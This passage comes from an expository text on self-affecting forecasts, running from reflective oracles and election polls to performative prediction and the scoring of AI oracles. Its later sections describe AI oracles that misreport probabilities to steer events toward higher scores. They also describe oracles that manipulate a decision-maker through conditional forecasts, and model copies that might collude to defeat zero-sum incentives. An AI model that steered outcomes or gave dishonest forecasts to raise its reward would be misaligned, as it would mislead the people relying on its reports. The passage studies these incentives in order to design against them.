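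### One oracle for everyone

These results assume that the agents consult the same oracle, and the rules often allow more than one oracle. Suppose two friends want to meet at one of two cafés. Each asks the oracle whether the other is more likely than not to go to the first café, goes there if the answer is yes, and otherwise goes to the second. The oracle could answer yes to both friends, no to both, or toss a separate fair coin for each. All three satisfy the rules, but with the coin tosses the friends miss each other half the time. Each oracle is right only about programs that consult it, so if the friends used different oracles, one might always get a yes and the other a no, and they would never meet.

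The oracle thus determines something that the players might have expected to choose for themselves. Its answers about programs that never stop are also unconstrained. Wyeth and colleagues note that any probability distribution over sequences, however hard to compute, is computable with some reflective oracle. Requiring the oracle to be limit-computable rules out the most extreme cases but still leaves many possible oracles.

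Wyeth and colleagues concede that a shared oracle is hard to justify for people or for independently built machines, but they offer some partial defences. A single agent can reasonably use one oracle to model both itself and its surroundings. Its predictions still converge if the real world contains no oracle, provided the world behaves like one of the programs on the list. People's reasoning about each other has to stop somewhere, and an oracle is one possible model of how it stops. More speculatively, members of one culture, or the parts of one mind, might share something that plays the oracle's role.

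The defence for a single agent is sound, but the others do little to solve the original problem. Kalai and Lehrer wanted to explain how players who start with separate beliefs reach an equilibrium, but players with a common oracle already agree on a lot before their first move. These players still have to learn which strategies they face, so the oracle results explain more than simply assuming an equilibrium would.

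*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers a different oracle, which answers questions about one universal mixture of programs rather than each program separately. Programs that run forever contribute nothing to that mixture, so this oracle cannot assign outputs to them. However, all agents must share a prior as well as an oracle. They can also ask only a limited number of questions before each action, so they can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead and must rely on predictions of their own behaviour after that.

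The other main objection is that these agents have unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation, partly because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve itself. But they point out that a program can at least approximate reflective AIXI by running the search for the oracle and using its current answers, while the original AIXI may be even harder to compute. Leike and colleagues hope such approximations will lead to practical methods.

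Sterkenburg's objection to approximating Solomonoff's predictor applies here too, since a real player eventually has to stop the search. In matching pennies, the player would then toss a coin with whatever bias the search had reached. If that bias were 60% heads, an opponent with enough computing time to repeat the calculation could win 60% of the rounds.

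## Public forecasts of elections and markets

An economist who forecasts next year's prices has to publish a number, unlike agents that predict one another through a shared oracle. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that publication makes economic forecasting impossible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe his reasoning in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. A forecast with enough authority and reach changes what people buy, sell and produce, and so changes the outcome it was supposed to predict. Adjusting the forecast for this reaction seemed useless to him, because people would react to the adjusted forecast too. One of his examples was Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing from Moriarty by train and has to choose between getting off at Dover, the terminus, and getting off at an earlier stop. Whichever station Holmes picks, Moriarty can follow the same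 reasoning and be waiting there.

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani disagreed with Morgenstern in a paper on prices, and Herbert Simon did so in a paper on elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public prediction will still come true.

### An election forecast

Simon considered two ways in which voters might respond to a poll. Some might switch to the candidate who is behind (the underdog effect), and others to the one who is ahead (the bandwagon effect). Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50% costs the candidate a quarter of a point. After a forecast of $P$, the candidate's share is

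$$R(P) = 0.60 - 0.25\,(P - 0.50).$$

A pollster who publishes the private prediction of 60% will be wrong, because the candidate will then get 57.5%. Solving $R(P) = P$ gives 58%, which is still correct after everyone has read it. If voters instead prefer the expected winner, the minus sign in $R(P)$ becomes a plus and the correct public forecast is 63.3%.

Simon proved the general case with Brouwer's theorem, which guarantees a correct forecast whenever the result varies continuously with it.

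The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to mean that a forecaster could keep revising the forecast until it matched the vote. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani called this a tempting mistake. If the underdog effect is six times as strong, so that each extra point in the forecast lowers the candidate's vote by 1.5 points, the correct forecast is 54%. But a pollster who starts at 60% and publishes each resulting vote share as the next forecast would go to 45%, then 67.5%, then 33.75%, moving further from 54% each time. A pollster who knows how voters react can solve for the correct forecast instead.

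As in the bank example, an election can have several correct forecasts, and they can differ on who wins. In a close race, for example, a candidate might get 51% without a poll, with a strong bandwagon effect giving $R(P) = 0.51 + 1.5(P - 0.50)$ for forecasts between 40% and 60%. If the pollster publishes 48%, the candidate gets 48% and loses. By continuity, there must be at least two more correct forecasts, one below 40% and one above 60%, so the pollster could name either winner and be exactly right.

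Real voters may react much less. *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967) cites a review of the research then available, which found no evidence that polls and early results had a large net effect on elections, but some evidence of several small effects. If the effects are small, a correct public forecast will be close to the private one.

### Objections to the theorem

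In a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the cosmologist John Barrow objected that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to choices, because they are discrete. This is true of vote counts, since 1,000 voters cannot give a candidate 58.03% of the vote. But if voters change their minds one at a time as the forecast rises, some forecast is correct to within one vote. And if each voter's probability of choosing the candidate varies continuously with the forecast, the theorem applies exactly to the expected share. Discrete votes are therefore a minor problem, and continuity fails seriously only when many people switch at the same forecast.

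Official thresholds can cause such a switch. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise it does nothing and there are many. No single forecast is correct, as in the rain town example, which differs only at exactly 50%. The forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing two conditional forecasts, one of many cases without distancing and one of few cases with it. Both are correct whatever the government decides. But if the government always chooses distancing, nobody can check the forecast for no distancing.

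Even when a correct public forecast exists, the forecaster needs to know a great deal to find it. Suppose wheat farmers plant more when they expect a higher price, so the price at harvest is $9 - 0.5E$ dollars, where $E$ is the price they expect. Without a forecast, the farmers expect last year's price of 10 dollars, and the price will be 4. If a forecaster publishes 4 and everyone believes it, the farmers plant less and the price will be 7. The correct public forecast is 6, because the price will be 6 if the farmers expect 6.

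That calculation assumes that the farmers fully trust the forecast. If they instead expect the average of the forecast and last year's price, a forecast of 6 dollars leads to a price of 5, and the correct forecast is 5.20. Palacio-Vera (2023) makes this objection to Grunberg and Modigliani's model in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. The forecaster must know every equation of the market and how far people will believe the announcement, so a correct forecast might exist but never be found.

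Palacio-Vera's model suggests that the problem is less serious when people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do when they avoid a road they expect to be crowded. These people correct their expectations after each error, and the forecaster doesn't need to know how much they believe the forecast. The forecast's credibility matters much more when people copy each other, as in a bank run. A forecast can then come true because everyone believes it, even if no correct private prediction was possible.

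Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that correct private prediction was possible and concluded that it was the main difficulty. They were somewhat too confident about public prediction. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that, in a general model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

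### Stability and optimality

Machine learning usually assumes that a model's predictions do not affect the data. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, drops this assumption. A prediction is *performative* if it changes the distribution of the outcome it predicts. The *distribution map* takes each model $\theta$ to the distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ of the data that appear once the model is in use. A reaction function is a distribution map for a single yes-or-no event. The framework covers models that make a separate prediction for each of many people, whereas the economists of 1954 considered one central forecast.

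Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss of model $\theta$ on an example $z$. A model $\theta_S$ is *performatively stable* if no rival does better on the data that $\theta_S$ produces:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_S)}\,\ell(z;\theta_S) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_S)}\,\ell(z;\theta) \quad \text{for all } \theta.$$

A model $\theta_O$ is *performatively optimal* if no rival does better when each is judged on the data it produces itself:

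$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_O)}\,\ell(z;\theta_O) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta) \quad \text{for all } \theta.$$

A model's *performative risk* is its loss on the data that results from its deployment. Policy regret similarly evaluates each alternative under the reactions that alternative would have caused. A strictly proper scoring rule makes the true probability the only best report when the report has no influence on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under such a rule, if the forecaster may choose any probability, a forecast is stable exactly when it is a fixed point.

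Suppose a video platform displays a video more prominently when it predicts a higher probability that a visitor will watch it. After a prediction of $p$, the visitor watches with probability $0.2 + 0.6p$. The only fixed point is 50%, and its expected squared error is 0.25. A prediction of 100% is off by 20 points, since the visitor then watches only 80% of the time, but its expected squared error is 0.20. A prediction of 0% has the same expected squared error. Predictions of 0% and 100% are therefore performatively optimal, while 50% has the highest expected squared error of any prediction.

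But retraining would lead the platform to 50%. If it starts at 80% and replaces each prediction with the frequency it observes, its predictions fall to 68%, 60.8% and then 56.5%, and its squared error rises from 0.232 towards 0.25. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) describes another case, in which methods for finding stable points converge to a model with the highest performative risk.

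Hardt and Mendler-Dünner attribute the difference to two ways of achieving a low loss. A model can *learn*, by fitting the current data well, or *steer*, by moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. The platform steers when it predicts 100%. At a stable point, learning cannot reduce the loss any further, but steering may reduce it a lot. They compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never give a reason to doubt it.

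### Finding a valid predictor without knowing the reaction

Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that retraining converges to a stable model if the data change only slightly and gradually with the model. Many real decisions don't meet this condition. Schools, for example, often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, so a tiny change in the prediction can change the outcome. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes this condition when predictions affect only the outcome.

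Let $x$ be what a doctor knows about a patient, such as age and smoking history, $p$ the published probability of heart disease, and $y$ the outcome, which is 1 if the patient develops the disease and 0 otherwise. The forecast may change the patient's treatment and habits but not the patient's history. The chance of disease may depend on $x$ and $p$ in any way, including jumps. For a list $\mathcal{C}$ of tests, each of which gives a case a weight $c(x,p)$ between −1 and 1, Perdomo calls a predictor valid if

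$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,c(x,p)\,(y-p)\,]\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } \mathcal{C}.$$

If the only test gives everyone a weight of 1, the forecasts only need to be right on average. Adding a second test that gives smokers a weight of 1 and everyone else 0 requires the forecasts to be right on average for smokers too. This property's full name is *performative multicalibration*.

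Defensive forecasting keeps errors of this kind small over a sequence of cases, even if each outcome depends on the forecast just published. Perdomo converts this method into a single predictor for future patients.

1. Run the algorithm on $n$ patients in turn. Before each patient, the record so far determines a rule that assigns a forecast to every possible $x$. Publish the forecast, observe the outcome and update the record.
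2. Save all $n$ rules and stop learning.
3. For each new patient, choose one of the saved rules at random and publish its forecast.

On any test, the expected error for a new patient is the average of the errors that the $n$ rules were expected to make when they were first used. The errors they actually made differ from this only by luck, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the algorithm kept the actual errors small. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error on every test is therefore at most

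$$\frac{\text{Regret}(n)}{n} + 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{C}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of tests and $\text{Regret}(n)$ is a bound on the total error that the algorithm can accumulate on any test. For a finite list of tests that vary continuously with the forecast, the first term is at most $\sqrt{|\mathcal{C}|/n}$. With 100 tests, a million patients and $\delta$ = 1%, the bound is 1 percentage point plus 1.2, or about 2.2 points in total.

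This is an impressive guarantee for a method that never estimates the reaction, but it is weak for small groups because the 2.2 points are an average over all patients. If a test counts only a group that makes up 10% of patients, the forecasts for that group could be off by 22 points on average. For a group of 1%, the bound exceeds 100 points and so guarantees nothing. The predictor also depends on patients and doctors reacting as they did during training. The original algorithm doesn't need this assumption because it never stops updating.

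### Tests that jump

The random choice in step 3 does not conceal the forecast, because the outcome may depend on what the predictor actually publishes. Exact calibration therefore remains impossible in the rain town. If one test counts only forecasts below 50% and another counts only the rest, every predictor has an error of at least 25 points on one of them, however it randomizes.

Perdomo's informal summary refers to passing all bounded tests, which would include these two. The theorems cover only tests that vary continuously with the forecast. In the rain town, a predictor can pass such tests by alternating between 49.99% and 50.01%, as the office did.

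The list of tests also has to be chosen before the predictor is built. The finished predictor's saved rules don't change, so someone who has them could design a continuous test steep enough to separate its low forecasts from its high ones. Perdomo's guarantee is compatible with the older impossibility results because it allows any reaction but limits the tests, while the impossibility results use a test that jumps where the reaction does.

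### Valid forecasts that explain nothing

A valid predictor is also performatively stable for yes-or-no events, if the list includes suitable tests. Compare its squared error with that of a rival $h(x)$ on the same data:

$$(y-h)^2 - (y-p)^2 = (p-h)^2 + 2\,(p-h)\,(y-p).$$

The first term on the right is never negative. If the list includes tests with weights $p$ and $h(x)$, the average of the second term is close to zero, so the rival cannot do noticeably better. This result applies to rivals that use only $x$. In the rain town, a rival that could also use the published forecast would be right every day.

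*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends this result to predictions that also change the data people supply, as when loan applicants adapt their applications to a bank's credit model. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a learning algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, choosing at random among all the models it has produced is stable in the long run, however people react. In the rain town, an office that retrains only on the latest day alternates between 0% and 100%, like the office that tested only its average. If it retrains on all the days so far, its forecasts settle near 50%, and a random choice among them becomes stable. Randomizing is necessary because a single stable model may not exist, and finding one can be PPAD-hard even when one exists.

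But Perdomo also shows that a stable, valid predictor can be nearly as bad as possible. In his example there are no features, and the chance of the event after a forecast of $p$ is

$$g(p) = \begin{cases} p + 0.01 & \text{if } p \le 0.5, \\ p - 0.01 & \text{if } p > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

This function has no fixed point. A predictor that chooses between 50% and 50.1% with equal probability is one percentage point too low half the time and one point too high the other half. Its average forecast still equals the frequency of the event, 50.05%. The predictor can pass any finite list of continuous tests to any desired accuracy by moving the two forecasts closer together.

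The valid predictor's forecasts barely vary, so they explain none of the variation in outcomes. Its expected squared error is about 0.25, within about 0.0001 of the largest that any constant forecast can have. If it always forecast 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time, and if it always forecast 100%, the event would happen 99% of the time. In either case the expected squared error would be 0.01, a twenty-fifth of the valid predictor's, although the forecasts would still be off by one percentage point, as the valid predictor's are.

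A forecaster may also need to give a range, such as a price between 5 and 6 dollars, that contains the result 90% of the time. Perdomo's theorem does not guarantee this. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) measures how strongly the data react to the predictions with a number $L$. If $L$ is below 1, useful ranges are possible, but they require about $1/(1-L)^2$ times as much data as without a reaction, which is 100 times as much when $L$ is 0.9. If $L$ is 1 or more, no method can guarantee that its ranges are both reliable and informative.

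Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a correct public forecast exists when reactions are continuous, and Perdomo showed how to find one that passes a chosen list of continuous tests even when they are not. Neither result is a reason to publish that forecast instead of another. If the event in Perdomo's example is heart disease, a forecast of 0% leaves almost everyone healthy and a forecast of 100% makes almost everyone ill. Both forecasts are equally accurate, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them, as in the bank example. Perdomo suggests that the loss function could include aims other than accuracy, for example by counting cases of disease.

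Accuracy can conflict with the purpose of a forecast. If a school predicts that a student has a 30% chance of graduating and therefore gives the student extra help, and the student graduates, the forecast has a squared error of 0.49. A forecast of 90% that led the school to do nothing might have been more accurate but much worse for the student.

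## An AI oracle rewarded for accuracy

When a school helps a struggling student graduate, its pessimistic forecast for that student looks inaccurate. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy therefore has a reason to avoid such forecasts and to prefer ones that make the future easier to predict. This is a problem for what AI safety researchers call an *AI oracle*, a system that only answers questions or makes forecasts. (It is unrelated to the halting and reflective oracles of computability theory.) Supporters hope that an oracle would be safer than a system that pursues goals in the world, but if people respond to its forecasts, it can still change the world by choosing what to forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the worst case, in which an oracle could prefer forecasts that lead to people's deaths because dead people are much easier to predict than living ones.

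### What the quadratic rule pays

Suppose an oracle reports a probability $p$ for some event. Under the *quadratic scoring rule*, it earns $1-(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $1-p^2$ if it doesn't. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

$$S(p,q) = 1 - (p-q)^2 - q(1-q).$$

The oracle's penalty thus has two parts. The first, $(p-q)^2$, is for inaccuracy. The second, $q(1-q)$, is for uncertainty, and it falls from 0.25 when the event has a probability of 50% to zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to. When the report doesn't affect the event, the oracle can reduce only the first part, and it does best by reporting $p = q$, so the rule is strictly proper. When the true probability is $g(p)$, the report affects both parts, and a less accurate report may lower the total penalty by making the event less uncertain.

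Suppose the oracle forecasts whether a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target. Backers prefer campaigns that look likely to succeed, so a higher forecast attracts more money. For one campaign, the probability of success after a forecast of $p$ is $0.45 + 0.25p$. A second campaign's backers respond more strongly to the forecast, and its probability of success is $0.3 + 0.5p$. In both cases the only fixed point is $p = 0.6$.

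| Campaign | Report | True probability | Inaccuracy penalty | Uncertainty penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.7600 |
| First | 65% | 61.25% | 0.0014 | 0.2373 | 0.7613 |
| Second | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.7600 |
| Second | 100% | 80% | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.8000 |

For the first campaign, no report scores higher than 65%. For the second, the expected score is $0.7 + 0.1p$, which rises with the report $p$. The oracle therefore announces that success is certain when the true chance is 80%.

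Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero shows how far the best-paid report is from the truth, provided the report is neither 0 nor 1:

$$p - g(p) = g'(p)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

The error is the slope of the reaction multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. For the first campaign, this is 0.25 times 15 points, or 3.75 points. The oracle can also gain by reporting too low a probability. If backers keep their money when success looks likely, the probability might be $0.9 - 0.5p$, which also has its fixed point at 60%. The highest-scoring report is then 57.5%, because the lower forecast worries backers enough to raise the chance of success to 61.25%.

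### Why other proper rules have the same problem

A different payment rule might seem to solve this. Let $G(p)$ be the expected score of an honest report $p$, which for the quadratic rule is $1 - p(1-p)$. In 2007 Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery showed that a rule is strictly proper exactly when it has the form

$$S(p,q) = G(p) + G'(p)(q-p)$$

for some strictly convex $G$, that is, a curve that bends upwards everywhere. (Where $G$ has a corner, the slope of any line that touches the curve from below can replace $G'$.) The oracle's expected score is the height at $q$ of the line that touches the curve at $p$. The curve lies above all these lines, so the honest report is best when $q$ is fixed. But a curve that bends upwards can't be flat. Some probabilities must therefore earn an honest oracle more than others, and an oracle with any influence over the probability has a reason to use it.

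Oesterheld and colleagues use this to prove that, for every strictly proper rule and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction with no other fixed point for which some dishonest report scores higher than the honest one. They start with an event whose probability always equals the report, so every report is honest but some score higher than others. They then pull the probability very slightly towards the chosen fixed point. If the reaction is $0.05 + 0.9p$, for example, 50% is the only honest report, and its expected score under the quadratic rule is 0.75. A report of 100% makes the event 95% likely and has an expected score of 0.95.

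Such cases are typical. If the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the report with the highest expected reward has zero probability of being a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. Under the quadratic score, the error is zero only if the reaction function is flat at the chosen report or the report is exactly 50%, and a random function almost never has a fixed point where either condition holds.

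The same calculation for a general rule gives $p - g(p) = g'(p)\,G'(p)/G''(p)$. Let $L_f$ be the steepest slope of the reaction function, $L_G$ the steepest slope of $G$, and $\gamma$ the smallest value of its second derivative. Then

$$|p - g(p)| \le \frac{L_f L_G}{\gamma}.$$

For the quadratic rule, $L_G = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$, so the error is at most half the slope of the reaction. The error is 3.75 points for the first campaign, where the bound is 12.5, and 20 points for the second, where the bound is 25. If $L_f$ is below 1, the report is also within $L_f L_G/\bigl(\gamma(1-L_f)\bigr)$ of the only fixed point.

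The logarithmic rule, which scores the oracle by its logarithmic loss, does somewhat better. Language models are normally trained to predict text with this same objective. The penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite, so the oracle never reports that the second campaign is certain to succeed. Its highest-scoring report is about 82%, which leads to a true probability of 71%. For the first campaign, it would report 64.6%, almost the same as under the quadratic rule.

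### How large the errors are

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated oracles scored with the quadratic rule. With two outcomes and a linear reaction, for slopes up to 0.5, the error reaches the bound at some position of the fixed point. As the slope rises above 0.5, the largest error starts to shrink, because the event's probability follows the forecast so closely that even an extreme report is nearly accurate.

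The researchers generated 1,000 random linear reactions with five outcomes and found the highest-scoring report for 948 of them within their time limit. They measured error as the square root of the summed squared differences between the reported and true probabilities. The average error was 0.10, roughly the result of overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. A quarter of the errors were larger than 0.138. The researchers conclude that errors above 5–10% are common in this setting. Errors tended to be larger when the fixed point was far from equal probabilities, and this mattered slightly more than the strength of the reaction.

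These figures describe randomly generated reactions, many of them strong. Most forecasts probably have much less influence on what they predict. If raising a forecast by 10 points changes the true probability by only 0.2 points, the quadratic rule can't produce an error larger than one point. The problem is therefore most serious for forecasts that many people read and act on, where errors would also do the most harm.

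### Repairing the rule

For a yes-or-no event, a designer can make the error as small as desired. The error depends on the ratio $G'/G''$. An exponential curve, $G(p) = e^{Kp}/K$, keeps this ratio at $1/K$ everywhere, so the error is at most $L_f/K$. With $K = 25$, the oracle reports 61.3% for the first campaign, and the true probability is 60.3%.

The guarantee comes with very uneven incentives. The expected score lost through a small misreport is proportional to $G''$, so with $K = 25$ it is about 270,000 times as large when the true probability is 75% as when it is 25%. An AI system trained this way might learn to forecast well near 75% and hardly at all near 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

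With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. For weak reactions, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee is at least proportional to the strength of the reaction. With two outcomes, the oracle can misreport only by raising or lowering a single probability, and the exponential rule penalizes both heavily. With three, it can also shift its report among forecasts that would give an honest oracle the same expected score. That score is a convex function of the forecast, and no convex function curves sharply enough along these shifts everywhere to prevent the error.

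A different repair is to stop paying for certainty. No proper rule can do this from a single outcome, because $G$ would have to be flat, but it becomes possible when several outcomes follow the same forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes to charge the oracle an estimate of its inaccuracy alone. If a share $\bar{x}$ of $n$ events happen after a report of $p$, the penalty is

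$$(\bar{x} - p)^2 - \frac{\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})}{n-1}.$$

The first part includes some random error, since $\bar{x}$ rarely equals the true probability exactly, and the second part subtracts the expected amount of that error. On average, the penalty equals $(p - g(p))^2$, which is zero at every fixed point and positive everywhere else. For the first campaign, an oracle that reports 65% now has an expected penalty of 0.0014 and gains nothing in return. The method needs at least two outcomes per forecast, so a website that forecasts thousands of similar campaigns could use it, but a newspaper writing about a single bank could not.

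### Which honest forecast?

An oracle that always reports a fixed point may still have several to choose from. The newspaper's AI system can honestly report a 10%, 60% or 90% probability of a bank run. Under the quadratic rule, the honest reports of 10% and 90% both score 0.91, while 60% scores only 0.76. The rule therefore rewards a report that means the bank will probably survive as much as one that means it will probably fail. If dishonest reports are allowed, the highest-scoring report is 100%, which makes the run 94.6% likely and scores 0.946. Under the logarithmic rule, the oracle would report about 97%, which makes the true probability about 94%.

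Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point that lies between two others never earns the highest reward. This rules out the 60% forecast as the best choice. Which of the outer two earns more depends on the shape of $G$. The exponential rule always gives a higher reward when the event is likelier, so it favours the 90% forecast. Its mirror image, $G(p) = e^{-Kp}/K$, favours the 10% forecast.

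A regulator who wants the bank to survive could choose the mirror image. That seems reasonable for a bank run, since almost everyone agrees which outcome is better. But someone has to make this judgement for every question the oracle answers, and a designer who uses a standard formula has still made a choice. Using only the penalty for inaccuracy favours no fixed point, but then something else, perhaps an accident of training, determines whether depositors read 10% or 90%.

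### Training that ignores the influence

So far the oracle has chosen whatever report earns the highest expected score. Whether a trained system would do so depends on how its developers use the scores. Under the quadratic rule, the slope of the expected score has two parts:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,S(p, g(p)) = 2\,\bigl(g(p) - p\bigr) + (2p-1)\,g'(p).$$

The first part moves the report towards the current probability of the event, and the second rewards changing that probability. In the second campaign, the first part is zero at 60%, but the second is 0.1, so an oracle that follows both parts raises its report. A *stop-gradient* makes training software treat a quantity as constant when it computes slopes. Applying one to $g(p)$ removes the second part, and the first part is zero only at a fixed point.

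Treutlein and Hudson, two of Oesterheld's co-authors, point out that ordinary training on outcomes has the same effect without any special instruction. If the oracle reports 60%, training moves the report up in proportion to the error of 0.4 if the campaign succeeds, and down in proportion to the error of 0.6 if it fails. These adjustments cancel out when 60% of such campaigns succeed. The calculation compares each report with the outcome that followed, and does not account for whether another report would have changed the outcome.

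Reinforcement learning can give the opposite result with the same scoring rule. The oracle tries various reports, and training makes the ones that scored well more frequent. For the second campaign, reports of 50%, 60% and 70% earn 0.75, 0.76 and 0.77 on average, so the reports drift upwards until they reach 100%. Methods that learn an expected score for each possible report also end up at 100%. So does a search over training procedures that keeps whichever one accumulates the highest score, even if each of those procedures uses stop-gradients.

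Repeated retraining and training with a stop-gradient both lead to honest reports when the reaction is mild. Retraining fails when the slope of the reaction is below −1, as it did for the pollster whose corrections moved further and further from 54%. Small gradient steps with a stop-gradient would bring that pollster to 54%, because near a fixed point they converge whenever the slope is below 1. Neither method would settle on the 60% forecast of a bank run, where the slope is about 1.2.

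How an oracle reasons could matter as much as how it learned. Treutlein and Hudson imagine an oracle with two parts, one that sets the report to match the current belief and one that updates the belief in response to the report. If neither part accounts for the other, they can settle only at a fixed point. If the reporting part moves first and accounts for the update, it chooses the report with the highest reward instead.

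Policy regret is the better measure for a player in a reactive environment but the wrong one for an oracle, because keeping it low requires the oracle to choose reports that steer events toward the highest score. Treutlein and Hudson instead define regret by holding the actual outcomes fixed and comparing the oracle's score with those of experts who see its report before giving their own. If the scores are suitably bounded, the oracle's average regret goes to zero exactly when its average inaccuracy does. Similarly, in their model of a prediction market, if each trader is small, nobody gains much by moving the price to influence the event, and the equilibrium price is close to a fixed point.

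Stop-gradients look like the better choice whenever people will read the forecasts. The resulting reports are honest, and the system doesn't select among futures to improve its score. But the guarantee covers only what training rewards, and a trained model may behave differently in new situations. Hudson describes several ways steering could return. A model might search through possible reports for the one with the highest expected score. Companies might keep only the models that perform best, which would select on the full score. Or a model trained only on past events, which it could not influence, might learn to pursue high scores in general and then discover that its new forecasts do influence events.

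### Two oracles in competition

Conditional forecasts, such as one of Covid cases with distancing and one without, remove the influence a forecast has on the outcome through the decision it informs. But they also give the oracle a new way to manipulate that decision. Suppose a company will launch whichever of two products has the better forecast. The first has a 50% chance of success and the second a 25% chance. An honest oracle expects a score of 0.75, because the company launches the first product. If the oracle instead reports 20% for the first product and 25% for the second, the company launches the second, and the oracle expects 0.8125. Nobody discovers the lie, because the first product never goes on sale.

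Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who devised this example, proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent the problem for a company that always picks the option that looks best. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* shows that if the decision-maker can respond to forecasts in arbitrary ways, the oracle may gain by misreporting even its forecast for the option that the decision-maker takes.

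Paying the oracle a share of the company's profit would align their interests. The company could add an accuracy bonus, worth less than the difference between the two products, so that the oracle also reports the chosen product's chances correctly. This works if the company can put a value on every outcome. Hudson objects that people often can't, and that an outcome could change what they value.

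Hudson proposes to use two or more oracles and pay each one its own score minus the average score of the others. With two oracles and the quadratic rule, the uncertainty penalty is the same for both, so it cancels. If $q$ is the true probability for the chosen product, the first oracle's expected pay is

$$(p_2 - q)^2 - (p_1 - q)^2.$$

An oracle now gains nothing by steering the company towards a predictable product, because its rival benefits equally. For each product, the company believes the more favourable of the two forecasts, and it launches the product that looks best on those forecasts.

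Suppose both oracles report 20% for the first product. The company launches the second, both oracles are right about it, and each scores zero. But either oracle could report the true 50% for the first product. The company would then launch that product, and the honest oracle would gain $(0.2-0.5)^2 = 0.09$, while its rival would lose as much. Likewise, if both exaggerate the second product's chance as 60%, one of them can switch to the true 25%. The company still believes the higher figure and launches the product, and the honest oracle gains 0.1225.

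The theorem extends this to any number of options and outcomes. If the oracles know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best option and all the oracles honestly report the probabilities of its outcomes. Hudson also proves that among rules that don't favor any particular outcome, option or oracle, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The decision-maker can choose quickly among many options by repeatedly asking the oracles to compare two halves of the list, so a thousand options take ten comparisons.

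A toy experiment supports the theorem. Random neural networks set the probabilities of eight outcomes for each of eight actions, and a simulated user chose an action based on the model's forecasts. The model's training deliberately included the effect of its forecasts on the user's choice. With an ordinary score, the model became very accurate about the actions the user took but less accurate about the others, and the user's benefit soon stopped rising. With zero-sum scores, accuracy across all actions and the user's benefit both kept improving. In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of the model reduced the manipulation faster and further than training that removed the incentive to influence the user.

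One weak point of the scheme is that the list of options must cover every way the forecast can influence the outcome. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes. A forecast of a disappointing meal might then lead the professor to order something cheap. The problem is harder when depositors read a forecast about a bank, because there is no single decision to list.

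The second weakness is that the incentive for honesty depends on each oracle treating its rival's report as fixed. Two copies of one model might not do this, as the cooperating copies in the prisoner's dilemma show. If each copy takes its own report as evidence of what the other will say, it expects the reports to match and both copies to score zero whether or not they are honest, so it has no incentive to be honest. Hudson's training avoids this by holding the rival's report constant when it computes slopes, but a system that reasons about its copies after training could still behave differently.

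### Forecasting systems in 2026

The theory assumes an oracle that knows how people will react to its forecasts. AI systems were well below the best human forecasters in 2025 but had nearly caught up by the summer of 2026. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the lead had fallen to 0.26 points by that summer, far too small to be statistically significant, although professionals still took the top four individual places. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on another set of questions. An AI system then won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial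 intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

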